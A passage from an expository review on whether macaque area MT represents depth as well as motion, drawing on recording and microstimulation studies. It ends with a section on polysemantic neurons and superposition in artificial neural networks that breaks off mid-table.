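where p is how often a disparity occurs. A large n means that the neurons are most precise about common disparities, while a smaller n means that their precision is spread more evenly. In theory, n = 2 preserves the most information overall and n = 0.5 is best for telling disparities apart. The exponents for V1 and V2 were 1.3 to 1.7 times as large as the one for MT, mainly because more MT neurons prefer large disparities. MT therefore seems to represent disparity in a form better suited to judging differences in depth, although the analysis doesn't show that the monkeys use it for this.

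### Depth signals from still dots

Experiments that use only moving stimuli cannot show whether MT neurons signal depth without motion. Some early studies had suggested that MT neurons respond little or not at all to stationary stimuli. When a monkey views a still scene, its eyes usually rest for a few hundred milliseconds between jumps, and during these pauses the image on the retina hardly moves. Palanca and DeAngelis (2003), in *Macaque Middle Temporal Neurons Signal Depth in the Absence of Motion*, asked whether MT contributes to vision during the pauses. DeAngelis and colleagues had found a hint that it might in 1998, when nine of the 12 disparity-selective MT sites they tested with stationary patterns had the same disparity tuning as with moving ones.

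Palanca and DeAngelis had monkeys look at a point in the centre of a screen full of random dots. They independently varied the disparity, direction and speed of the dots inside each neuron's receptive field. Burnston reports that 34 per cent of the neurons responded at least a third as strongly to stationary dots as to moving ones, and that some preferred stationary dots. Disparity tuning curves had similar shapes for stationary and moving dots, and the strength of disparity selectivity did not differ significantly. Disparity information was present from about 70 milliseconds after the dots appeared and stayed strong for a few hundred milliseconds, about as long as a normal pause between eye movements.

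This is the best evidence from recordings for Burnston's claim that MT represents depth. The dots were stationary, so motion could not explain a difference in firing between near and far dots. But about two thirds of the neurons responded less than a third as strongly to stationary dots as to moving ones, so the finding is much weaker for them.

The result is also less direct evidence for contextualism than for a depth signal in MT. The neurons' disparity tuning was much the same with and without motion, so one fixed rule for combining direction, speed and disparity might explain both sets of responses. Such a rule would fit both Barack's view that MT always has both capacities and the view that a population carries both features at once.

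### A cylinder that can turn either way

In 2001, Dodd and colleagues tested MT with a picture of a transparent, dot-covered cylinder. Its direction of rotation depends on which way the near and far dots move. Only disparity shows which surface is in front, and without it both people and monkeys see the rotation switch direction.

The monkeys reported which way the front surface was moving. According to Burnston, both their choices and the firing of MT neurons changed steadily as the disparity increased. A single neuron's firing predicted the monkey's choice on individual trials better than in earlier studies that used motion alone.

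A neuron needs tuning to both features to distinguish the two rotations. Suppose the neuron in the table above fires at 4 spikes per second for near dots moving down, and simply averages its responses to the two surfaces. If the near dots move up and the far dots move down, it fires at (60 + 1)/2 = 30.5 spikes per second. If both directions reverse, it fires at (4 + 15)/2 = 9.5. In general, the difference between the two responses is

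½ × [f(up) − f(down)] × [g(near) − g(far)],

which is ½ × 56 × 0.75 = 21 here. If the neuron ignored either direction or disparity, one of the brackets would be zero and it would respond equally to both rotations. Separable tuning is therefore enough to distinguish them, even if the neuron's preferred direction never reverses with depth.

Burnston argues from the steady rise in firing that the neurons conveyed the amount of disparity, not only which way the cylinder seemed to turn. But average firing could also rise steadily in a neuron that followed only the perceived rotation, because with more disparity the monkey would see the cylinder turn one way on a larger share of trials. The experiment is better evidence that MT neurons combine direction with depth than that they represent depth separately.

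### Relative disparity and tilted surfaces

The studies so far mostly concern absolute disparity, which depends on an object's distance relative to the point of gaze. Relative disparity is the difference between the absolute disparities of two objects, or of two points on one object, and is more useful for judging shape. If two surfaces have disparities of 0.3 and 0.1 degrees, their relative disparity is 0.2 degrees, and it stays the same if their disparities change to 0.5 and 0.3. Until the early 2010s, many researchers thought that MT handled only absolute disparity and that V4 and neighbouring areas handled relative disparity.

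Krug and Parker tested this in 2011 with two overlapping planes of dots. They varied the front plane's disparity to find the value that made a neuron fire most, then changed the rear plane's disparity and measured again. That value should stay the same if the neuron responds to absolute disparity, but shift with the rear plane if it responds to relative disparity. For example, a neuron that fires most when the planes are 0.2 degrees apart should respond best with the front plane at 0.3 degrees when the rear plane is at 0.1, and at 0.5 when the rear plane is at 0.3. Dividing the shift in the neuron's best value by the rear plane's shift gives 1 for purely relative tuning and 0 for purely absolute tuning.

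Individual neurons ranged between the two types, and Burnston reports that the average shift differed significantly from zero. Both planes always moved, the front one in the neuron's preferred direction and the rear one in a non-preferred direction. So the experiment shows that some MT neurons are sensitive to relative disparity in moving scenes, but it does not show that they signal it in still ones.

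In 2012, Sanada and colleagues studied tilt, the direction in which a surface leans away from the viewer. A viewer can judge tilt from differences in disparity or speed across the surface, or from its texture. The researchers presented each cue alone and then all three together. The dots always moved in the neuron's preferred direction, so the direction of motion gave no information about tilt.

Of the neurons they recorded, 59 per cent were selective for tilt with disparity alone, with speed alone and with all the cues together. Another 15 per cent were selective with speed alone and the combination, 10 per cent with disparity alone and the combination, and 2 per cent with texture alone and the combination. Some neurons preferred the same tilt whether disparity or speed defined it, while others preferred different tilts. The researchers could explain nearly all the responses to the combined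 cues with a weighted sum:

combined response = a × disparity response + b × speed response + c × texture response.

For most neurons, both a and b were positive. Some gave more weight to disparity and others to speed, with no clear division into two groups. Many gave no weight to texture. Burnston takes the range of weights as evidence that neither motion nor depth has priority across the population. The range suggests that disparity does more than slightly adjust a motion signal. But a moving, sloping surface produces both disparity and speed cues, so neurons that represent the layout of moving surfaces would also be expected to show this result.

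### Colour as a comparison

Dobkins and Albright's 1994 experiments are a useful comparison because colour affected MT neurons only as a cue to motion. In the first experiment, a grating of red and green bars moved in steps and the colours swapped at each step, so the nearest border between colours moved one way and the nearest bar of the same colour moved the other way. When red and green were equally bright, MT neurons responded to the direction in which the borders moved. When one colour was clearly brighter, they responded to the direction of the same-coloured bars, which now also matched in brightness.

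In the second experiment, each border moved to a point midway between two earlier borders, so the borders gave no clue to the direction. The researchers measured how well a neuron distinguished opposite directions with the index

DI = (P − N)/(P + N),

where P is its response when the motion is in its preferred direction and N is its response to the opposite direction. Rates of 30 and 10 spikes per second, for example, give 0.5. The neurons still had significant scores when colour was the only cue, although these were generally lower than with differences in brightness. Burnston considers this hard to explain by brightness or borders alone, so the neurons may have had some information about which colour was which.

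Even so, the neurons signalled the direction in which the grating moved, and neither experiment provided evidence that they represented red or green when nothing moved. But some MT neurons do signal depth without motion.

### Testing the four defences

The input defence, in which MT uses disparity as a cue to calculate motion, works well for the rotating cylinder. There, disparity shows which of two opposite motions belongs to the front surface. The defence is much less convincing for stationary dots. The neurons distinguished between disparities in patterns that were all equally still, so there was no difference in motion for disparity to help calculate. Disparity might help an area confirm that nothing is moving, but that would not explain why the neurons distinguished between these patterns.

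Separable tuning doesn't support the modulation defence, because it gives no reason to treat motion as the main signal and depth as the influence. In a separable neuron, g(disparity) scales the direction tuning curve without changing its preferred direction, but direction scales the disparity tuning curve in the same way. A defender needs some other asymmetry, such as neurons that signal direction at every disparity but signal disparity only when something moves. Many MT neurons may be like this, because they respond weakly to stationary dots, but the neurons that respond well to stationary dots don't fit this pattern.

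Timing counts against the possibility that the modulation comes from later areas or from attention, as with the illusory edges in V1. Burnston argues that a later area would need time to combine information and send a signal back, but Dodd and colleagues found that MT responded to disparity as quickly as to motion. Attention to motion also cannot explain why MT neurons distinguish disparities when nothing is moving.

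According to the output defence, other areas use MT's motion signals to judge depth. Burnston does not test this defence separately. Some depth judgements probably rely on these signals, because the relative speeds of different parts of an object can reveal its shape. But this reliance would not explain why MT neurons themselves respond to disparity, since they do so before another area uses their output.

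According to the differentiation defence, MT would have a motion part and a depth part. DeAngelis and Uka found that the few neurons without disparity tuning were not grouped together, so the patches of weak disparity tuning do not seem to be a separate motion part. They suggested that neighbouring neurons in these patches have less similar preferences. For example, suppose one neuron fires at 30 spikes per second for near dots and 10 for far ones, and its neighbour does the reverse. A multi-unit recording of both gives 40 spikes per second for near and far dots alike, and so seems to have no disparity tuning.

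Even if the patches with weak disparity tuning do specialise in motion, the rest of MT would still represent both motion and depth. Strength of disparity tuning has almost no relationship to strength of direction tuning, so sites with strong disparity tuning generally carry information about direction too. The division could still matter for behaviour, because DeAngelis and Newsome found that, in two of three monkeys, microstimulation affected direction judgements mainly at sites with weak disparity tuning.

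### Motion in three dimensions

Someone who thinks each neuron represents one feature can accept that MT neurons respond to both motion and depth, and say that the two are aspects of a single, richer feature. Maunsell and Van Essen concluded in *Functional properties of neurons in middle temporal visual area of the macaque* (1983) that the neurons' selectivity for direction, speed and fixed disparity made MT well suited to analysing motion in three-dimensional space.

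This could mean that MT represents an object's velocity in three dimensions, including movement towards or away from the viewer. Maunsell and Van Essen did not find neurons that responded best to movement in depth, but later researchers did. *Activation of the Human MT Complex by Motion in Depth* cites studies in which many macaque MT neurons were selective for motion towards or away from the animal. These neurons responded to differences between the velocities of the two eyes' images and to changes in disparity over time. In the paper's experiment, the human counterpart of MT and its neighbouring areas also responded when a moving shadow made an object appear to move in depth. The scans could not show whether the same neurons responded to both the shadow and disparity.

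However, movement in depth corresponds to a change in disparity, whereas most MT neurons also prefer a particular fixed disparity. An object can move left at the same velocity at two different distances, and an area that represented only velocity would not distinguish between the two distances.

More plausibly, MT represents motion at a particular distance. This explains joint tuning and the responses to the rotating cylinder. It also fits Born and Bradley's report that about half of MT neurons fire less when a moving pattern extends beyond the centre of their receptive field. The reduction is greatest when the surrounding pattern has the same direction and disparity as the centre. These neurons therefore respond most when an object differs from its surroundings in motion or depth, as a moving animal often does.

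Depth can also help a moving animal detect other moving objects. As a monkey moves sideways, the images of stationary objects move across its retinas at speeds that depend on their distance. For a stationary object, the depth suggested by this motion should match the depth suggested by disparity, so a mismatch can reveal that an object is moving independently. *A neural mechanism for detecting object motion during self-motion* describes MT neurons whose preferred depth differs between the two cues, and proposes that the brain uses them to detect such objects.

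The stationary dots are harder to explain as "motion at a particular distance." One could count them as moving at zero speed, and Palanca and DeAngelis described neurons that preferred stationary dots as one end of a continuous range of speed preferences. That is a reasonable description of the neurons' speed tuning, but if stillness counts as motion, "motion at a particular distance" applies to every visible surface and no longer distinguishes a motion area from one that represents surfaces in general. A small number of neurons that Nguyenkim and DeAngelis tested in 2003 present a similar problem, because they kept their preferences for how a surface leans even when its dots moved at random.

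Separable tuning is consistent with either one rich feature or two simple ones. It makes direction and depth easy to recover independently, which suits two features, but the same neurons respond systematically to the pair and are completely specific to neither property, which suits one. As Pohl and colleagues' measures showed, including more properties in the feature can always raise specificity. A better test is whether an animal can use the depth signal while ignoring direction, and vice versa.

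## Does the brain use both signals in area MT?

MT neurons could carry a depth signal that the rest of the brain doesn't use. Cicmil and Krug (2015), in *Playing the electric light orchestra*, give an example of an unused disparity signal. When every light dot in one eye's image matches a dark dot in the other's, some neurons in the visual cortex still respond consistently to the disparity, but people see no coherent depth.

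Researchers can test whether a signal is functional, in Pohl and colleagues' sense, by changing it directly. They can do this in MT with microstimulation because neighbouring neurons there tend to have similar tuning.

### Shifting judgements of motion

In 1990, Daniel Salzman, Kenneth Britten and William Newsome used microstimulation to test whether monkeys rely on MT's direction signals (described in detail in Newsome, Britten and colleagues, 1990). A monkey watched a patch of dots that covered the receptive fields of the neurons near the electrode. Some of the dots moved together, either in the neurons' preferred direction or in the opposite one, while the rest moved at random. The monkey reported the direction by looking at one of two targets and got a reward only for a correct answer. On half the trials, chosen at random, the researchers passed a 10-microamp current through the electrode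 while the dots were visible.

The researchers summarised the answers with a psychometric curve, which plots how often the monkey chose the preferred direction against the strength of the motion. Strength is the percentage of dots that move together, counted as positive for the preferred direction and negative for the opposite one. The curve is S-shaped, and one can write it as

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−k(c + s))),

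where P is the share of choices in the preferred direction, c is the strength of the motion, k sets the steepness of the curve, and s is the effect of the current.

Suppose k is 0.1. Without the current, s is 0, and the monkey chooses the preferred direction on 50 per cent of trials when c is 0 and on 73 per cent when c is 10. If the current makes s equal to 10, the curve moves 10 units to the left. The monkey now chooses the preferred direction on 73 per cent of trials even when c is 0, and the experimenter has to move 10 per cent of the dots the opposite way to bring this back to 50 per cent. The leftward shift therefore measures the effect of the current in units of the stimulus. Here, the current affects the monkey's choices as much as an extra 10 per cent of dots moving in the preferred direction. A flatter curve would mean that the current made the monkey less accurate.

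In two of the experiments, the shifts were equivalent to 7.7 and 20.1 per cent of the dots. Across three monkeys, the current had a significant effect at 30 of 62 sites, and at 29 of these it shifted choices towards the preferred direction. At two sites a quarter of a millimetre apart, where the neurons preferred opposite directions, the current biased the monkey's choices in opposite directions. The effect was much weaker or absent when the dots lay outside the receptive field at the electrode. According to Cicmil and Krug, a current of 80 microamps removed the bias and made the monkeys less accurate, perhaps because it spread to neurons with other preferences.

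Newsome and colleagues think it unlikely that the current pushed the monkeys' eyes towards a target without affecting any motion signal, partly because the targets' positions varied widely between experiments and had no systematic relationship to a particular direction of motion. Ditterich, Mazurek and Shadlen (2003) found that stimulation also made monkeys choose the preferred direction more quickly, as expected if it added to the evidence for that direction.

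The monkeys might also have noticed the current and used it as a cue, but they had no reason to follow it, since doing so reduced their rewards. They partly compensated for the bias by choosing the opposite direction more often, even on trials without the current. Cicmil and Krug take this as a sign that the monkeys could not tell which trials had the current, because they would have earned more by compensating only on those trials.

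### Shifting judgements of depth

DeAngelis, Bruce Cumming and Newsome used the method to study depth perception in 1998. Two monkeys judged whether a set of dots was nearer or farther than the point of gaze, while other dots at random depths made the task harder. Stimulation had a significant effect at 43 of 65 sites. At 42 of these, it shifted the monkeys' choices towards the neurons' preferred disparity.

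The dots always moved in the neurons' preferred direction, whether the dots were near or far, so a stronger motion signal would not have favoured either answer. The result therefore counts against the output defence, the claim that other areas work out depth from a pure motion signal in MT.

The researchers repeated the task with stationary dots in one monkey, stimulating 12 sites where the current had affected its judgements of moving dots. Stimulation biased the monkey's choices at nine of these sites. The average shift across all 12 was equivalent to 27.9 per cent of the dots, compared with 25.8 per cent when the dots moved. Small eye movements would still have caused a little motion on the retina, but the monkey seems to have relied on MT's signals to judge depth when there was almost no motion to see. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that disparity in MT only specifies how far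 away a motion is.

### Direction judgements at sites with different disparity tuning

In the early motion experiments, the researchers showed all the dots at the distance of the point of gaze and did not measure the disparity tuning of the sites they stimulated. DeAngelis and Newsome suspected that differences in disparity tuning might explain why the current had affected motion judgements at some sites and not at others.

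They stimulated 102 MT sites while three monkeys judged the direction of moving dots: 38 sites in monkey S, 36 in monkey T and 28 in monkey R. All the sites were strongly tuned to direction. The researchers placed the dots at the disparity that made the neurons at each site fire most, although the monkeys did not need the disparity to answer. They measured the strength of each site's disparity tuning with the index

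DTI = (R_max − R_min) / (R_max − R₀),

where R_max and R_min are the responses to the best and worst disparities, and R₀ is the activity with no stimulus. For example, a multi-unit recording with 450 spikes per second at the best disparity, 250 at the worst and 50 with no stimulus has an index of 200/400 = 0.5.

In monkey S, stimulating a site with a disparity tuning index of 0.37 shifted the psychometric curve by 38.7 per cent of the dots. Stimulating another site, with an index of 0.87, had no significant effect. Across the sites in monkeys S and T, stimulation affected direction judgements less where disparity tuning was stronger (r = −0.69 in monkey S and −0.52 in monkey T). Disparity tuning accounted for 48 per cent of the variation in the size of the effect in monkey S and 27 per cent in monkey T. In monkey R, there was no relationship (r = −0.025), and stimulation often affected direction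 judgements at sites with strong disparity tuning.

The available measurements don't support one possible explanation, that strongly disparity-tuned sites carry poorer information about direction. DeAngelis and Newsome did not measure full direction tuning curves at the stimulated sites, but their separate recordings had shown no relationship between direction tuning and disparity tuning. At the stimulated sites, disparity tuning was also unrelated to how strongly the neurons fired (r = −0.09) and to how much the preferred direction varied nearby (r = −0.05).

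Monkeys T and R also took part in the depth experiments. In monkey T, stimulation affected depth judgements more at sites with stronger disparity tuning (r = 0.45, 32 sites). Stimulating weakly tuned sites had large effects on direction judgements and little or no effect on depth judgements, while the reverse was true at strongly tuned sites. Because the current affected depth judgements at strongly tuned sites, its failure to affect direction judgements there was not due to the tissue making it ineffective.

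DeAngelis and Newsome favour the explanation that the monkeys used different strategies. The disparity of the dots changed between experiments. Neurons with weak disparity tuning respond well at any disparity, so a monkey could rely on the same ones every time. To use the strongly tuned neurons well too, it would have to switch to different ones whenever the disparity changed. Monkeys S and T may have settled on the simpler strategy during their long training, while monkey R used any neurons that responded well to the dots.

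If so, monkey R drew on more neurons, and we might expect it to do better. It did need less motion to judge the direction. Its average threshold was 16.1 per cent of the dots, compared with 21.5 per cent for monkey S and 22.8 per cent for monkey T. With only three animals, this could be a coincidence. The two kinds of patch might instead send signals to different parts of the brain. DeAngelis and Newsome could not rule this out, but monkey R would then have to be wired differently from the other two.

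These results partly support the differentiation defence, which divides MT into a motion part and a depth part. In monkey T, one set of sites mostly affected direction judgements and another mostly affected depth judgements. But the defence requires each part to represent only one feature, and the sites with strong disparity tuning were also tuned to direction. The division was in how the monkeys used the signals. It did not appear in monkey R's direction judgements, and different training might have removed it if it came from a strategy.

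### How far monkeys can ignore the other feature

DeAngelis and Newsome also tested whether the current's effect on direction judgements depended on how far away the dots were. At one site, the neurons responded best to a disparity of 0.1 degrees, and the current shifted the curve by 17 per cent of the dots when the dots had that disparity. It had no effect at −0.5 degrees, where the neurons responded poorly, and the 17 per cent shift came back when the researchers returned the dots to 0.1 degrees.

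To compare sites, they calculated

selectivity ratio = (E_P − E_N) / (|E_P| + |E_N|),

where E_P and E_N are the shifts at the preferred and non-preferred disparities. For this site the ratio is (17 − 0)/(17 + 0) = 1, and a site with equal shifts at both disparities would have a ratio of 0. In the 65 cases where the current had a significant effect at one or both disparities, the ratio rose with the strength of disparity tuning, but only loosely (r = 0.37). The researchers thought that some electrodes might have been close to a boundary between neurons that preferred near and far disparities, in which case the current would have activated both.

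Monkeys can therefore judge direction when disparity is irrelevant, but they do not completely ignore it. During training, the researchers tried mixing two disparities within a block of trials, but stopped because the dots' disparity biased the monkeys' choices of direction when the motion was weak.

*A Leaky-Integrator Model as a Control Mechanism Underlying Flexible Decision Making* describes an experiment in which monkeys switched between the two judgements, with the colour of the fixation point indicating on each trial whether to report the direction of the dots or their depth. Ryo Sasaki and Takanori Uka found in 2009 that MT neurons' firing correlated with the monkeys' choices to a similar degree for both judgements. Such correlations are weaker evidence than microstimulation that the brain uses these signals.

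In the neighbouring area MST, electrical stimulation at a single site has affected two judgements. *Causal contribution of optic flow signal in Macaque extrastriate visual cortex* reports an example site where neurons preferred clockwise rotation and rightward movement. Stimulating this site made the monkey choose "clockwise" more often when judging rotation and "rightward" more often when judging sideways movement.

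### Stimulating MT during judgements of a rotating cylinder

In the tasks described so far, the monkey needed only one feature to answer. In *A Causal Role for V5/MT Neurons Coding Motion-Disparity Conjunctions*, Kristine Krug and colleagues used a task that required both direction and disparity. Two monkeys judged which way a transparent, dot-covered cylinder was turning, as in the recordings by Dodd and colleagues. The researchers stimulated 48 sites with 20 microamps of current, 28 in one monkey and 20 in the other. They chose sites where the neurons preferred the same direction and the same disparity over 0.3 millimetres.

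When the near dots move right and the far dots move left, the cylinder turns counterclockwise as seen from above. When both directions reverse, it turns clockwise. Imagine four groups of neurons, one for each combination of direction and depth, and suppose that the monkey bases its judgement on

evidence for counterclockwise = (right-near + left-far) − (right-far + left-near).

If the dots have no disparity, the cylinder is ambiguous and all four groups respond equally, say at 10 spikes per second. The table shows what happens if the current adds different kinds of signal.

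| Signal added by the current | Right-near | Left-far | Right-far | Left-near | Evidence for counterclockwise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Rightward motion at every depth | 14 | 10 | 14 | 10 | 0 |
| Near depth in every direction | 14 | 10 | 10 | 14 | 0 |
| Both of the above, added separately | 18 | 10 | 14 | 14 | 0 |
| Rightward motion at the near depth only | 14 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 4 |
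| Rightward motion at the far depth only | 10 | 10 | 14 | 10 | −4 |

A pure motion signal strengthens rightward motion on both surfaces. This favours counterclockwise rotation on the near surface and clockwise rotation on the far surface, so the effects cancel. A pure depth signal strengthens both directions on the near surface, and their effects also cancel. Only a signal for a particular direction at a particular depth changes the judgement.

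The results matched the predictions for such combined signals. At one site that preferred rightward motion and near disparities, the current made the monkey choose counterclockwise more often. At another site in the same monkey that preferred rightward motion and far disparities, the current made it choose clockwise more often, although the shift was smaller.

To compare sites, Krug and colleagues divided each shift by the monkey's threshold, defined as the standard deviation of the bell-shaped curve underlying the psychometric curve. The median shift was 0.38 of the threshold, towards the rotation that the neurons preferred. If the monkey would otherwise choose each rotation half the time, a shift of this size raises the preferred one to about 65 per cent of choices. The current had a significant effect at 31 of the 48 sites, and the shift was away from the preferred rotation at only three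 of these.

The effect of stimulation reversed with a site's preferred depth, which a pure motion signal would not produce even if the monkeys watched only the near surface. In that case, stimulating any site that preferred rightward motion would make the near surface seem to move right, and the monkeys would report counterclockwise rotation whatever the site's preferred depth. The median shift towards the predicted rotation was similar at near and far sites (0.39 and 0.32), but only nine of the 48 sites preferred far disparities, so the evidence for the reversal comes from a small sample. Krug and colleagues did not stimulate any sites without disparity tuning, and doing so might have had a small effect.

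At least some of the stimulated neurons must have affected the judgement through their combination of direction and depth, although the experiment can't show which ones. The current activates many neurons at once, perhaps all those within about 0.1 to 0.15 millimetres of the electrode, so a site that prefers rightward motion and near disparities might be a mixture of direction specialists and depth specialists. But adding the two specialists' signals separately would not change the evidence, as the table shows, and a monkey couldn't judge the rotation from such specialists alone because they respond equally to both rotations.

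Krug and colleagues used the same type of curve to compare their results with those of the 1998 depth experiment. The median shift was 0.42 times the threshold in the cylinder task and 0.22 times the threshold in the depth task. They suggest the shift was larger in the cylinder task because fewer MT neurons are suitable for judging the cylinder, so the current activates a larger share of them. But they also stimulated for two seconds per trial instead of one, which may have increased the effect.

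They also picked sites with consistent tuning to both features and matched the cylinder's position, size, speed and direction to the neurons' preferences. DeAngelis and Newsome similarly accepted only sites with strong and consistent direction tuning. The experiments therefore show what MT neurons can contribute under favourable conditions. We cannot infer from the share of sites with significant effects how much of MT contributes in ordinary vision.

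### Tuned neurons with no detectable effect

Some neurons are tuned to a feature that an animal is judging but do not seem to affect the judgement. Uka and DeAngelis stimulated disparity-tuned MT sites during two depth tasks. In the coarse task, monkeys had to distinguish dots well in front of the point of gaze from dots well behind it, amid visual noise. In the fine task, they had to detect a small difference in disparity between a patch of dots and the ring around it. Stimulation biased their judgements only in the coarse task, although some of the neurons were sensitive enough to disparity to account for the monkeys' performance in the fine task.

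The fine task depended on relative disparity, the difference between the patch and the ring. Uka and DeAngelis suggested that most MT neurons signal absolute disparity in this arrangement, which would explain why the current had no effect. Krug and Parker found sensitivity to relative disparity in MT, but they used two overlapping planes of dots instead of a patch and a ring. Area V4 contains many neurons that signal relative disparity between neighbouring surfaces, and stimulating it biases fine depth judgements. Monkeys do not use MT neurons for the fine task, even though the precision with which these neurons distinguish disparities might suggest that they do.

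Cicmil and Krug describe similar cases for motion. Richard Born and colleagues stimulated MT while monkeys followed a moving target with their eyes. The current shifted the eye movements towards the neurons' preferred direction only at sites where motion in the surroundings reduced the neurons' response. In MST, some neurons are tuned to the animal's heading through both vision and signals from the balance organs of the inner ear. Stimulating these neurons biased judgements of heading based on vision but not those based on balance, perhaps because the neurons were only weakly tuned to the balance signals.

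A lack of effect from stimulation is harder to interpret than a positive result, because the current might not have activated enough of the right neurons. That explanation is less convincing when stimulation in the same area affects another judgement, as in these experiments on depth and heading.

### The effect of training

An animal's experience can also determine whether it uses MT's signals. In *Fine discrimination training alters the causal contribution of macaque area MT*, Chowdhury and DeAngelis temporarily inactivated MT in monkeys that had learned the coarse depth task, to test whether the monkeys needed it. *Structure and Function Come Unglued in the Visual Cortex* (Wallisch and Movshon, 2008), a commentary on the study, explains that learning the fine task as well abolished MT's contribution to the coarse one. It argues that this calls into question the principle of associating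 particular areas with particular functions, because experience can change which areas serve which functions.

Training affects judgements of motion too. In *The Contribution of Area MT to Visual Motion Perception Depends on Training*, Liu and Pack (2017) found that microstimulating MT biased monkeys' perception of motion after some kinds of training but only added noise after others. Their analysis suggests that training changes how much the monkeys rely on MT and how much on earlier visual areas.

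In *Focal optogenetic suppression in macaque area MT biases direction discrimination* (2018), researchers used light to silence small groups of MT neurons with similar tuning. This systematically affected the monkeys' choices and confidence at first, but the effects weakened over tens of minutes within a single session. The researchers suggest that later brain areas adjusted how they used MT's signals. An experiment that averaged over a long session could therefore underestimate how much an animal normally relies on MT.

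Someone who thinks areas have fixed functions can reply that training changes which signals later areas use, not which signals MT carries. In Barack's terms, MT would keep its capacity to signal depth after a monkey stopped relying on it. But if an area represents a feature only when the rest of the brain uses its signals, training can stop MT from representing depth for the coarse task, even though the dots and the question stay the same.

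## Why neurons in trained networks respond to several unrelated features

Many researchers studying artificial networks hoped that each neuron would stand for one understandable thing, as Barlow had hoped for neurons in the brain. They can test this more thoroughly than neuroscientists can, because they can record all of a network's neurons at once and read the weight of every connection. They also depend less on guessing which stimulus to try, because a computer can calculate how to change an image to increase an artificial neuron's activation.

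### A neuron for cats and cars

*Feature Visualization* (2017) used an algorithm to generate images that activate individual neurons in GoogLeNet, also known as InceptionV1, a network that classifies photographs. The algorithm started from random noise and repeatedly adjusted the image to increase one neuron's activation. Because a single image might show only one of the things that activate a neuron, the researchers also generated sets of images that differed from one another. One neuron's set showed several kinds of ball, which fit a single concept, but another's showed cats, foxes and cars. The researchers took mixed sets like this as a sign that neurons might be the wrong units for understanding a network.

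Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) were more hopeful in *Zoom In*. After thousands of hours studying individual neurons, they thought that most neurons, or in some cases other directions in a layer's activity, had an understandable meaning. Among their best examples were curve detectors, a family of neurons that each respond to curves at one orientation. When the researchers rotated an image, one neuron's activation fell as the next one's rose. They also worked out from the weights how the network detects curves, then built a replacement with hand-set weights that behaved much like the original neurons.

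Olah and colleagues described one neuron as responding to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. The images that the algorithm produced for this neuron contained a cat's eyes and whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts, with no sign of a shared visual property. Some face neurons in the medial temporal lobe, by contrast, do seem to respond to a property that their different stimuli share. Olah and colleagues called neurons like the cat and car one polysemantic and saw them as a serious obstacle to interpreting networks. If two connected neurons each respond to five features, the weight between them serves 25 possible connections between features, and nobody can interpret these one by one.

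Polysemantic neurons are also common in language models. *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (Black, Sharkey and colleagues, 2022) shows a neuron in GPT2-Medium that responds to commas in lists, adjectives such as "small" and "tired", and some prepositions. According to the Alignment Forum post *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*, Geva and colleagues found in 2020 that the neurons they examined in a small language model responded to an average of 3.6 identifiable patterns each.

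### Rotated features

A neuron can mix features even in a network with plenty of neurons, because the feature directions may not line up with the neurons' axes, as in Hacohen and Vishne's two-neuron example.

In some layers of a network, the choice of axes is arbitrary. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of word embeddings, the lists of numbers that language models use to represent words. If all the embeddings were rotated and the next layer's weights were adjusted to undo the rotation, the network's output would stay exactly the same. So it would be a coincidence if a feature lay along one of the axes.

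Other layers apply a function to each neuron separately, which makes the neurons' axes special. A common choice is the ReLU, which turns negative values into zero. In Hacohen and Vishne's example, features with values 2 and 8 give responses of 5 and −3, while values of 3 and 7 give 5 and −2. After a ReLU, both pairs become 5 and 0, so a later layer receives the same input in both cases. If each feature had its own neuron, the ReLU would leave these positive values unchanged. Elhage and colleagues call the axes of such a layer a "privileged basis". They think it makes features more likely to line up with neurons but doesn't guarantee it. Rotation is therefore a less natural explanation for mixing in these layers, although it remains possible.

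### Mixing left over from training

Training can also produce polysemantic neurons when a network has enough neurons to give every feature its own. Shi and colleagues describe experiments by Lecomte and colleagues on small networks with at least as many neurons as features. Training starts from random weights, so several features may by chance start out closest to the same neuron. If training also penalizes activity spread over many neurons, or adds noise, those features can stay with that neuron.

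Suppose each of 100 features lands on one of 100 neurons at random. On average, about 37 neurons would end up with no feature and 26 with two or more, so the network would have polysemantic neurons while others went unused.

Noise can also make mixing useful. In *dropout*, a common training method, the computer switches off a random share of the neurons at each step. Marshall and Kirchner (2024), in *Understanding polysemanticity in neural networks through coding theory*, calculate how this affects the amount of information a network can pass from layer to layer. If the share is D and the network has N layers with dropout, a code with no redundancy keeps only (1 − D)ᴺ of its original capacity. A code that spreads the same information over several neurons can correct the errors at each layer, so it keeps 1 − D. With D = 0.2 and five layers, the code with no redundancy keeps 33 per cent of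 its capacity and the redundant code keeps 80 per cent.

Spreading information in this way discourages a code in which each neuron represents one feature. But it also leaves less room for other features, so it works against what Olah and colleagues called superposition. They suspected that networks spread features over several neurons to fit more features into a limited number of neurons.

### A model of superposition

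*Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026) traces the idea to work on word embeddings by Arora and colleagues and by Goh. As Shi and colleagues explain, Arora and colleagues showed that, under certain assumptions about how people produce text, the embedding of a word with several meanings is approximately a weighted sum of vectors, one for each meaning.

Elhage and colleagues built small networks in which they could see superposition directly. The input is a list of d feature values, f₁ to f_d. The network has to squeeze them into a hidden layer with only m dimensions, where m is smaller than d, and then reconstruct the original list. The hidden activity h is

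h = Wf = f₁w₁ + f₂w₂ + … + f_dw_d,

where each column wᵢ of the weight matrix W is the direction of one feature. To read out feature i, the network multiplies h by that feature's own direction, adds a constant bᵢ, called the bias, and applies a ReLU:

readout of fᵢ = ReLU(wᵢ · h + bᵢ).

The product wᵢ · wⱼ measures how much two directions overlap, and is zero if they are at right angles. When feature j is active, it adds fⱼ(wᵢ · wⱼ) to the signal for feature i. Elhage and colleagues call this unwanted addition interference. An m-dimensional space has at most m directions at right angles to one another, so some interference is inevitable if the network represents more than m features.

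Training adjusts W and b to minimize the squared reconstruction error. The researchers controlled how much each feature's error counted, which they called its importance, and how sparse the features were. A sparse feature is zero on most inputs. Most properties of the world are sparse. For example, few photographs contain a dog's snout, and few sentences are about tax law.

### Two features in one dimension

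The smallest case shows why sparsity matters. Shi and colleagues work through a layer with one unit and two features, each of which is either 1 (active) or 0, independently of the other. The features have opposite directions, so

h = f₁ − f₂.

The network reads out f₁ as ReLU(h) and f₂ as ReLU(−h). If each feature is active 5 per cent of the time, the four possible inputs give these results:

| Active features | Share of inputs | h | Readout of f₁ | Readout of f₂ |
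|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 90.25% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
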